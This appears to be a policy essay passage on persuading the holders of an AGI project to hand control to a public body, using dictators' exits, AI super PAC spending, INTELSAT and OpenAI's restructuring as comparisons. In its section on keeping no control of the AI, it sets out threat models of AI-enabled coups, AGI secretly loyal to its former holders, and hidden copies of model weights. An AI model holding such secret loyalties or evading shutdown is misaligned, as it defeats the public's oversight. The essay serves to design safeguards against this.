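This dictator values safety much more than office, so barring him personally matters little to him, but dissolving the party matters a lot because it removes his protection. A dictator who cared mainly about ruling again would object to the bar far more than he does.

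Many rulers would probably also accept disclosure and end dates if the protection lasts through the years when they are most likely to face trial. An elderly ruler might settle for ten years, while a young colonel might want thirty. Excluding all the party's members is likely to be worse than dissolving it, because the ministers and officers who could have persuaded the ruler to leave would also turn against the deal.

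He must also consider that a new government could promise free competition and ban the party later. If staying is worth −20 to him, leaving is the better choice as long as the chance of a later ban is below about 47 percent. Negotiators can reduce that risk by making bans harder to impose. In Germany, for example, only the Constitutional Court can ban a party, whereas Bangladesh's interim cabinet banned the Awami League at a single special meeting.

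## Whether a political organisation could help the holders of an AGI project hand over control

Suppose a company has built AGI with some help from its government, and the public expects it to pass control to a wider body, such as an agency answerable to parliament or a board of several governments. The holders of the project could refuse, like a dictator who still has his army. Nobody has faced this choice yet, and the research on successor parties is about dictatorships, so applying it to a company is an extrapolation. We can use the dictators' record for ideas about what to look for, but not to estimate how likely a handover is to work.

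AI companies have already said that they should not hold such power alone. OpenAI (2026) pledged to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". It wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that governments, researchers, workers and the public should shape the future of AI. Anastasakos (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* that in September 2026 the heads of several technology firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that President Donald Trump called "morally binding".

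No court can enforce a moral obligation, so the commitment problem affects both sides. The public cannot be sure that the holders will hand over control, and the holders do not know how the new controllers will treat them.

### What each group would lose

The cost of exit differs a great deal between the people who would have to agree:

| Group | Punishment | Property | Office | Policy | Institution's standing |
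|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Small risk, unless they used the AI to break the law | Shares and pay | Their main loss | Their plans for the AI | The company's independence |
| Owners | Very small risk | Their main loss | Seats on the board | Little | The company's commercial future |
| Officials | Blame for what they approved | Little | Control of the programme | A military lead over rival countries | Their agency's budget and secrecy |
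| Technical staff | Very small risk | Shares and pay | Access to the most advanced work | Safety rules they helped to write | The team they work in |

An executive who has only built and sold a product has little to fear from a court, but one who has used the AI to spy on opponents could face prosecution after giving up control, much like a general with a record of repression. Handing over control therefore becomes riskier for the holders the longer they use the AI for their own ends, which is a reason to negotiate early.

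Owners do not run the system, but they may be able to sue or replace executives who give it away. Officials might accept a national agency but reject an international board that includes rival countries. Technical staff probably have the least to lose, because a new operator would need them, at least until the AI could do their work.

Staff may also disagree with their own executives, so an organisation that defends the executives' interests may not have the engineers' support. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that favours light regulation of AI. In May 2026 employees pressed the company's head of global affairs to explain its relationship with the network, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan,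 2026) reports that in July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival, the Guardrails Alliance.

### The fear of what successors will do

Some holders may refuse to hand over control because they expect the new controllers to misuse the system, for example by spying on citizens or deploying it before it is safe. This is a form of policy loss, but much more serious than the reversal of a privatisation, because the damage could be permanent and affect everyone. Paying executives would not settle this concern, because it would not make misuse any less likely.

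Negotiators should take this fear seriously without accepting it outright, since many dictators have believed that their country would collapse without them. They could ask the holders what safeguards would be enough. An executive who is sincerely worried should be able to name some and accept them once they are in place, while one who keeps raising new objections probably wants to stay in control.

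Some companies have proposed safeguards that could also apply to a public body. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, called for independent evaluation of dangerous models and a way for governments to slow or block their deployment.

The holders' fear of their successors may also be justified. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, published in 2024 by the research group Forethought, leaned against merging AGI projects, mainly because a single project would concentrate power and remove the rivals that could check it. A public body that took over the only AGI would also have concentrated power and no rivals to check it. Dividing control among several institutions would partly address both the holders' fear of their successors and the public's fear of the holders.

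### What AI companies and investors already fund

In the United States, AI companies, their executives and their investors already pay for large political organisations. Most of these are *super PACs*, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The three largest efforts in the 2026 elections were these:

| Organisation | Main known funders | Money | Aim |
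|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); the Brockmans ($25 million) | Started with about $100 million, ended with just over $20 million | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws |
| Meta's four super PACs | Meta | $65 million pledged, $25 million later refunded | Electing AI-friendly politicians in the states |
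| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit arm) | Nonprofit arm had raised over $80 million by the end of June | Stronger safeguards |

The figures for Leading the Future come from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), and the total for Public First comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave its money on the condition that it not be used to influence an election. But according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the nonprofit is tied to three super PACs and does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot easily see who pays for what. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave Public First $1 million.

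AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, most of it in party primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of the direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

The biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's law on large AI developers, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. After 35 elections, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money.

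Most of the candidates whom AI groups had backed in close races did badly in the general election on 3 November. The table is based on the results available the next day, as reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
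| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Marshall lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
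| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. The South Carolina money came from super PACs linked to Leading the Future, and Stan puts the sum at $4.8 million.

Groups that wanted stronger rules got the result they wanted in three of the four races they spent on, while Leading the Future lost both of its races. The national swing, rather than support for AI regulation, may explain most of these results. All nine people named in the second column are Republicans, and only Ricketts won, in a year when Democrats took control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*).

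The overall win rate of such an organisation is also a poor way to judge it. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how super PACs give small sums to candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

### Money without voters

These organisations have money but none of the other four resources that Loxton lists for successor parties, and their funding is less secure than it appears from the totals. Brockman told OpenAI staff in June that he had no plans to make a second $25 million gift, although the network had already announced it. Meta took its $25 million back in July and August. Unlike Taiwan's KMT, which owned businesses, a super PAC has to persuade its donors again before each election.

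Their brand is poor. The winner in South Carolina had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline", and on the same day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. People may object to a data centre because of noise or higher electricity bills without distrusting AI. But in a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Mexico's PRI, by contrast, still had many loyal supporters when it lost power.

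AI companies have almost no local organisation either. Super PACs mostly buy advertising, which leaves no branches or volunteer teams behind when it stops. An AI company has a huge number of users, but Myanmar's generals learned that a membership list can be a poor guide to votes, and using a chatbot is a much weaker commitment than joining an association.

Data centres might create some patronage, because they bring jobs and tax revenue that a mayor can take credit for. The ballot results suggest few voters are grateful for them so far.

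The two main networks show little cohesion. They spent about $23 million on opposite sides of a single primary, and White told WYSU (2026) that their antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". If one project reached AGI first, its rivals would have money and a strong motive to spend it opposing a party that the winner founded.

This record comes from companies that have not yet handed anything over, and a party founded by an AGI project might do better. If AGI had cured common diseases or greatly raised incomes, its builders could have a brand that no technology company has today, especially if they had also given up control willingly. But these benefits might arrive only when the project was already powerful enough not to need voters.

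### A party or a lobby

Unlike a successor party, Leading the Future and its rivals do not seek office. They finance politicians on both sides, like Chile's privatised companies. Leading the Future and Public First each have one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. So does Meta, whose newer committees are Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*.

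A lobby can get results without being popular. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, and the following year Congress passed a law on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency) that the crypto industry wanted. Few voters follow such laws closely, so a legislator risks little by supporting one but may face millions of dollars in hostile advertising for opposing it. White thinks much of Fairshake's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of it. They now have less reason to fear it, because it lost three of its four competitive general-election races in 2026.

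Lobbying may be more effective in the states, where there is less publicity. In *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, Johnson and Kimelman (2026) calculated that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least a fifth of the contributions to outside groups in California's legislative races. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a committee backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, where the company owns data centre campuses.

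A lobby of this kind may be enough for owners who mainly want to keep their property, but executives who fear that their successors will misuse the AI need much more. A lobby cannot vote in parliament and has no right to question the officials who run the system. A party with a few dozen seats could do both, and could hope to oversee the system one day. But this would only be possible if the new controller answered to an elected parliament. If control passed to a board of governments, the party would have no election to win and could only lobby.

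The existing networks were also built for a different purpose. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the pro-industry super PACs aim to block state rules on AI and punish lawmakers who push for them. Success would make it easier for the companies to keep control, much as the invented dictator's party could help him stay in office. Public First's programme is closer to a handover because it would give governments more power over AI, but the regulated companies would still keep their models and executives.

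### Keeping no control of the AI

A ruling party that leaves office after losing an election normally gives up control of the army, the police and the treasury. Myanmar's generals kept the army and took power back ten years later. An organisation of former holders that kept access to the AGI would be in a stronger position than those generals, and its members would still hold power.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson and two colleagues (Forethought, 2025), explains the general danger. Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse. AI that can do their work removes this check. Davidson and his colleagues were especially worried about AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

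A political organisation with exclusive access to the AGI could use it to plan campaigns, find compromising material or break into opponents' computers with a skill that nobody else could match. An AGI secretly loyal to its former holders would be worse, because it would still favour them after they had given up every password.

A handover would therefore need at least these conditions:

- *Access.* The organisation and its members can use the AI only on the same terms as other citizens.
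- *Changes.* Nobody from the old project can retrain the system or alter its instructions without the new body's approval.
- *Copies.* The project transfers or destroys every copy, and inspectors check that it has done so.
- *Loyalties.* Independent experts look for hidden loyalties before the handover, using the training records as well as tests of the system's behaviour.
- *Staff.* Engineers who move to the new body stop taking money from the old owners.

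The third condition is harder to check than the disarming of an army, because a general cannot hide a second army but an engineer could copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) onto a few drives. Running the copy on a large scale would still take many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors should look for those too.

Worried executives are likely to want a veto over dangerous uses, which conflicts with these conditions. A veto is a reserved power, and negotiators can treat it as they might have treated those of Myanmar's generals, by separating the power to block from the power to act. Former holders could have a minority of seats on a safety board that can delay a particular use, but they could not run the system themselves. They could still abuse this arrangement, since a group that can delay an urgent defence against a cyberattack can ask for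 something in return for letting it proceed. The board would need a way to overrule them, and their seats should have an end date.

Giving up all control also leaves the former holders exposed. A party's seats protect its founders only if the government obeys the law, and a government with sole control of an AGI might not need to. In Chile and Myanmar, the old rulers still had the army's support in the first years. Former holders of an AGI project would have no similar support, nor should they. Their safety would depend on dividing control of the AI among institutions that can stop one another, such as a parliament, courts and an independent operator. If negotiators cannot arrange that, a political party will add very little protection.

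Timing could be an even greater obstacle. Slater and Wong argue that ruling parties concede after a clear warning that their power has begun to decline. An AGI project may never get such a warning, because its system would keep improving and its executives would depend less and less on staff, investors and officials who could refuse to cooperate. The best time to agree on a handover is before the AGI exists, when no company knows whether it will have to give up control.

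## Whether a company or a financial stake could do the same

If an AGI project handed control to a public body, its investors and staff would lose shares and pay. A new company that sold the system's services under that body's rules could compensate them directly, which a party or a lobby could not. They could draw an income from the company, much as Taiwan's KMT did from its businesses. But the payments would have to continue for decades, so this arrangement would also face the commitment problem.

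### Five ways to pay the holders

| Form | Income | Influence the holders keep | Who could take it away | What would make the promise credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares without votes | Dividends, or the price if they sell | Almost none | A legislature, through a tax or seizure | Pension funds and ordinary citizens own the same shares |
| Capped share of profits | A percentage, up to an agreed total | None | Managers, by spending profits before anyone can share them | Outside auditors, or a share of revenue instead |
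| Licence fees | A payment for use of their models or patents | A veto, if they can withdraw the licence | The public body, by building a replacement | A contract that also covers later models |
| Contract to run the system | A yearly fee | A great deal, because they have the expertise | The public body, when the contract ends | A fixed term and a neutral arbitrator |
| Foundation | Nothing for themselves, but an endowment for causes they choose | Grants, and sometimes the right to appoint directors | Courts and charity regulators | Laws against diverting charitable money |

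Non-voting shares are the clearest way to separate money from power. A government would find them hard to seize if millions of people held the same shares through their pensions, which is how Turkey's military fund OYAK is protected. The shares lose this protection if the founders hold a special class that a law can single out.

A licence is riskier for the public than it looks, because holders who can withdraw it can shut the system down. The public body should own the models outright and owe the former holders only a fee.

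A cap lets voters see the limit on payments, but it may not last. When OpenAI first took outside investment in 2019, it capped its earliest investors' returns at 100 times their money, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI removed the caps in 2025.

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed in 2020, would have limited the owners' share in a similar way. An AI company would promise in advance to give away much of its profits above a threshold so high that only a transformative breakthrough could explain reaching it. The promise would cost little to make while such profits were unlikely. The owners would keep all profits below the threshold and part of those above it, but the clause would not get them to give up any control of the company. A company with profits on that scale could also afford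 to fight enforcement in court for years.

### How INTELSAT's members became shareholders

INTELSAT was a treaty organisation that ran communications satellites, and its members gave up control of it in return for shares. By 2001 it had 148 member countries. Each had chosen one telephone company, usually state-owned, to invest in INTELSAT and help manage it.

GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes INTELSAT's change from an intergovernmental organisation to a company. In the 1990s private satellite companies complained that they could not compete with INTELSAT, which had legal immunity and often paid no tax. INTELSAT's own decision-makers found that agreement among so many governments took too long. In 1999 it announced that it would become a company.

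The following March, Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which set conditions. The new company would need American licences, and the Act told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider the conditions when it decided whether to grant them. The change then took place in four steps:

1. In August 2000 the FCC granted conditional licences to an American company that INTELSAT had created to hold them, as the FCC later told Congress.
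2. In May 2001 the FCC found that INTELSAT's plan met the Act's requirements.
3. On 18 July 2001 INTELSAT transferred almost all its assets and debts to Intelsat, Ltd., a company in Bermuda. The members' telephone companies received shares in proportion to what they had invested.
4. A small treaty organisation stayed in existence to check that the company kept serving poor countries and those that depended on its satellites.

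Several limits protected competition. The company lost INTELSAT's immunities, and most of its directors had to have no ties to the former members. It had to deal at arm's length with New Skies, a separate company that had received some of INTELSAT's satellites. It also had to sell shares to the public by October 2001, because telephone companies that owned part of Intelsat had a reason to favour it over its rivals.

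Intelsat missed that deadline, and Congress and the FCC kept extending it. By May 2004 the former members still owned 76.6 percent, down from 86.1 percent at privatisation. Intelsat's board then agreed to sell the whole company to four private investors, and Congress dropped the strict requirement for a public sale. In April 2005 the FCC found that the company had substantially diluted its former members' ownership (Satellite Today, *FCC Says Intelsat In Compliance With ORBIT Act*, 2005). By that July the United States had repealed its special restrictions on dealings between Intelsat and New Skies (Satellite Today, 2005). SES, a Luxembourg satellite company, now owns both, having bought New Skies in 2006 and Intelsat in 2025.

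The way INTELSAT divided its shares is a good model for an AGI project. Nobody got the shares cheaply, so later governments had no obvious reason to demand them back, whereas Taiwan's government did demand back the KMT's property. The American licences also gave a regulator a way to enforce the conditions after the handover, although the repeated extensions suggest it was reluctant to use such a drastic threat.

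INTELSAT's members had much less to lose than the holders of an AGI project would. Fibre-optic cables had taken much of its telephone business, and nobody expected a satellite operator to become more powerful than a government. Control also passed from governments to private investors, the reverse of what an AGI handover would require.

### COMSAT and the proposal for an INTELSAT for AGI

INTELSAT's early years are a closer comparison, because a private company then ran the satellites for a group of governments. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, uses this period as a model for building AGI jointly.

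The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes in 1964. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percent from other members, so at least some European countries had to agree. COMSAT, a company that Congress had created and that sold half its shares to the public, managed the system and bought the technology from competing suppliers. Members had free access to the resulting inventions and technical data.

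In return for its early dominance of INTELSAT, the United States agreed to renegotiate the terms later. The new agreement, in force from 1973, capped the US share of the votes at 40 percent and gave COMSAT until 1979 to hand over management. COMSAT kept its investment and was the largest shareholder, with 21.8 percent, when INTELSAT became a company in 2001. An operator can therefore lose its management contract and keep its investment if the two are legally separate.

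MacAskill and Hadshar think the Americans accepted these terms partly because they expected their technological lead to shrink. They were willing to trade later influence for control over the first big decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. Forethought warns that the United States may refuse a similar bargain if its lead in AI is growing. An AGI company with a growing lead would have the same reason to refuse.

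MacAskill and Hadshar expect AGI's far greater value to make agreement easier in one respect, since even a small share could be worth an enormous amount. But they do not claim that countries should build AGI together, and they leave open how the members could enforce an agreement against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

### How OpenAI divided ownership and control

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its for-profit arm became a *public benefit corporation*, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit, and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division of ownership:

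| Owner | Share | Approximate value | Other rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | Appoints the directors; receives more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | Access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | – |

The Foundation controls the company through a special share, called Class N, rather than through its 26 percent stake. The share gives it almost complete power over who sits on the board. The campaigners Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary stock and still control the board.

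*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists further conditions set by Delaware's attorney general. When deciding safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A Foundation committee can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk limits.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the change, calls the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but identifies several weaknesses. With one exception, the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, where they had different duties. Shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but without the Foundation they cannot remove more than a third of the board in a year. If each share has one vote, the other shareholders could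 have reached two-thirds without the Foundation in October 2025 only with Microsoft's votes and about 84 percent of the shares held by neither Microsoft nor the Foundation.

The nonprofit also gave up its special claim to AGI and to the profits above the caps, in exchange for an ordinary stake, a possible bonus and powers over safety. OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern any AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, but neither is true any longer. The bonus depends on rapid growth, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the nonprofit towards releasing models too soon.

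Microsoft's terms have since changed. OpenAI still pays it 20 percent of its revenue, but only until 2030 and up to an undisclosed total, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The companies agreed in April 2026 that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison (2026) reads this as the end of a clause that had tied part of the deal to whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Anyone drafting payments to former holders should also avoid such a trigger, because billions of dollars would depend on a disputed definition.

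In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (O'Brien 2026). The Foundation's holdings were worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In July, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that California's attorney general was still investigating OpenAI.

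OpenAI's structure could help someone design a handover of control of an AGI, although OpenAI did not make such a handover itself. A public body could hold the equivalent of the Class N share while the former holders kept ordinary stock. The two attorneys general obtained 20 commitments from OpenAI and can go to court to enforce them. OpenAI's earlier promises about profit caps and AGI had no comparable protection and lasted only six years.

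### Proposals for a public stake

American politicians and AI executives have also discussed giving the public shares in AI companies that have not given up control. The proposals differ greatly in what they would leave to the present owners:

| Proposal in 2026 | Public share | Public control |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | 50% of the largest AI companies | A commission votes the shares |
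| OpenAI's reported offer | 1–5% | None reported |
| President Donald Trump's proposal | Not stated | Not stated |

Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax on companies, paid in stock, and split up companies that have both AI and other businesses. His office estimates that a 5 percent yearly dividend would give every American more than $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The president would nominate the seven commissioners from a list that Congress supplies. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill had no other official sponsors at the time. It will lapse unless this Congress passes it before January.

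OpenAI had talked with White House officials for over a year about donating shares to a public fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested other leading AI companies should also contribute 5 percent. The Trump administration has not decided what form the contribution would take. Fortune cites a report that the commerce secretary favours a sovereign wealth fund, while the treasury secretary would put the shares towards Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children.

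A public stake could protect the former holders' shares. A government that cut the company's dividends would also cut payments to its citizens, so voters would have a reason to object. But its financial interest in the company could also make the government a weaker regulator. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict of interest. The conflict would be worse if the government's income depended on a system it might have to shut down.

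### What $50 billion would buy

If the company that takes over the AGI is worth $5 trillion, about ten times OpenAI's value in October 2025, a 2 percent stake is worth $100 billion. An even chance that a later government will seize the stake lowers its expected value to $50 billion.

That would be a fortune to almost anyone, but some of the people who have to agree may already be rich. An executive with $1 billion, for example, might value each tenfold increase in her wealth at 10 points, on a scale where keeping control of the AGI is worth 100.

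| Offer | Expected money | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion stake, 50% chance of seizure | $50 billion | 10 |
| $100 billion stake, 25% chance of seizure | $75 billion | 15 |
| $1 trillion stake, 50% chance of seizure | $500 billion | 15 |
| $50 billion stake, no chance of seizure | $50 billion | 17 |
| $9 billion in cash at the handover | $9 billion | 10 |

Halving the risk of seizure is worth as much to her as a stake ten times larger. She would swap the risky $100 billion for about $9 billion in cash. Negotiators should therefore offer a smaller payment that is hard to reverse, and pay some of it at once. They also need to withhold some until inspectors confirm that the project has kept no copies of the AI, so an independent trustee could hold the rest for a few years.

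None of these offers is worth close to 100 points to her, and even all the money in the world would be worth less than that. If she is certain to keep control, she will refuse to sell it. Before AGI exists, however, she may think her company has only a one-in-ten chance of building it first. Refusing is then worth 10 points to her, which is less than a secure $50 billion is worth.

Money can also divide the holders. An investor who values money as the executive does, but values control at only 5, would take any offer in the table. Once the investors and engineers accept, the executive may be unable to continue without them. This pressure weakens as the AI makes her less dependent on them.

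Altman has no disclosed equity in OpenAI, although he sits on the boards of both the company and the Foundation, according to PitchBook (2026). Shares may not appeal much to someone who has run an AI company without a disclosed stake in it. A foundation might appeal more, since its founders could direct billions of dollars to medicine or AI safety without having control over the AGI. But if the foundation could also appoint the company's directors, its founders would regain much of the control they had just given up.

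### When the operator becomes the ruler

In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave Britain's East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, in return for a yearly payment. The Company had its own army and now the revenue to pay for it. Within a decade it stopped paying the emperor, and it went on to rule much of India while he kept his title.

The company that operates an AGI could gain power in a similar way without an army. Ministries might come to rely on its system for cyberdefence, tax collection and advice. The officials who supervise it would then depend on the company to explain what the system was doing.

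OpenAI's history shows that a formal right to dismiss executives may give little control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try to exercise control in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. His return supports Weissman's conclusion that the control was illusory, even though the board had tried to use it.

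The danger is greatest if there is only one system. Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) discusses whether the first developer of AGI could become a de facto world government. One possibility it lists is that competitors soon catch up and governments cope. But in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill favours an international project with a monopoly on developing AGI, and wants it to prevent the leading country from sliding into a dictatorship. The company operating the project would need equally strict limits, because no rival could replace it.

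The public body should therefore own the models and employ enough engineers to run them. COMSAT could be replaced partly because other companies built the satellites and the members could see the technical data. For an AGI, two companies could each run part of the system and regularly practise taking over the other's work. This would cost more and create more places from which someone could steal the models, but the public body cannot really end a contract if nobody else can do the work.

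The operator should receive a fixed fee, because a share of revenue would give it a reason to make the government more dependent on the system. Former holders with large stakes should not also run the operating company. The contract should bar the operator from funding election campaigns. When the two sides negotiate a renewal, the public body should have at least equal use of the AGI, because otherwise the company would have by far the better adviser.

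An operator might still refuse to leave when its contract ended. The trustee could cancel any shares it still held for the former holders, but losing $100 billion may not deter people who could keep a system worth $5 trillion. The public body would also need physical control of the data centres and their power supply, and staff who do not work for the operator and have practised shutting the system down.
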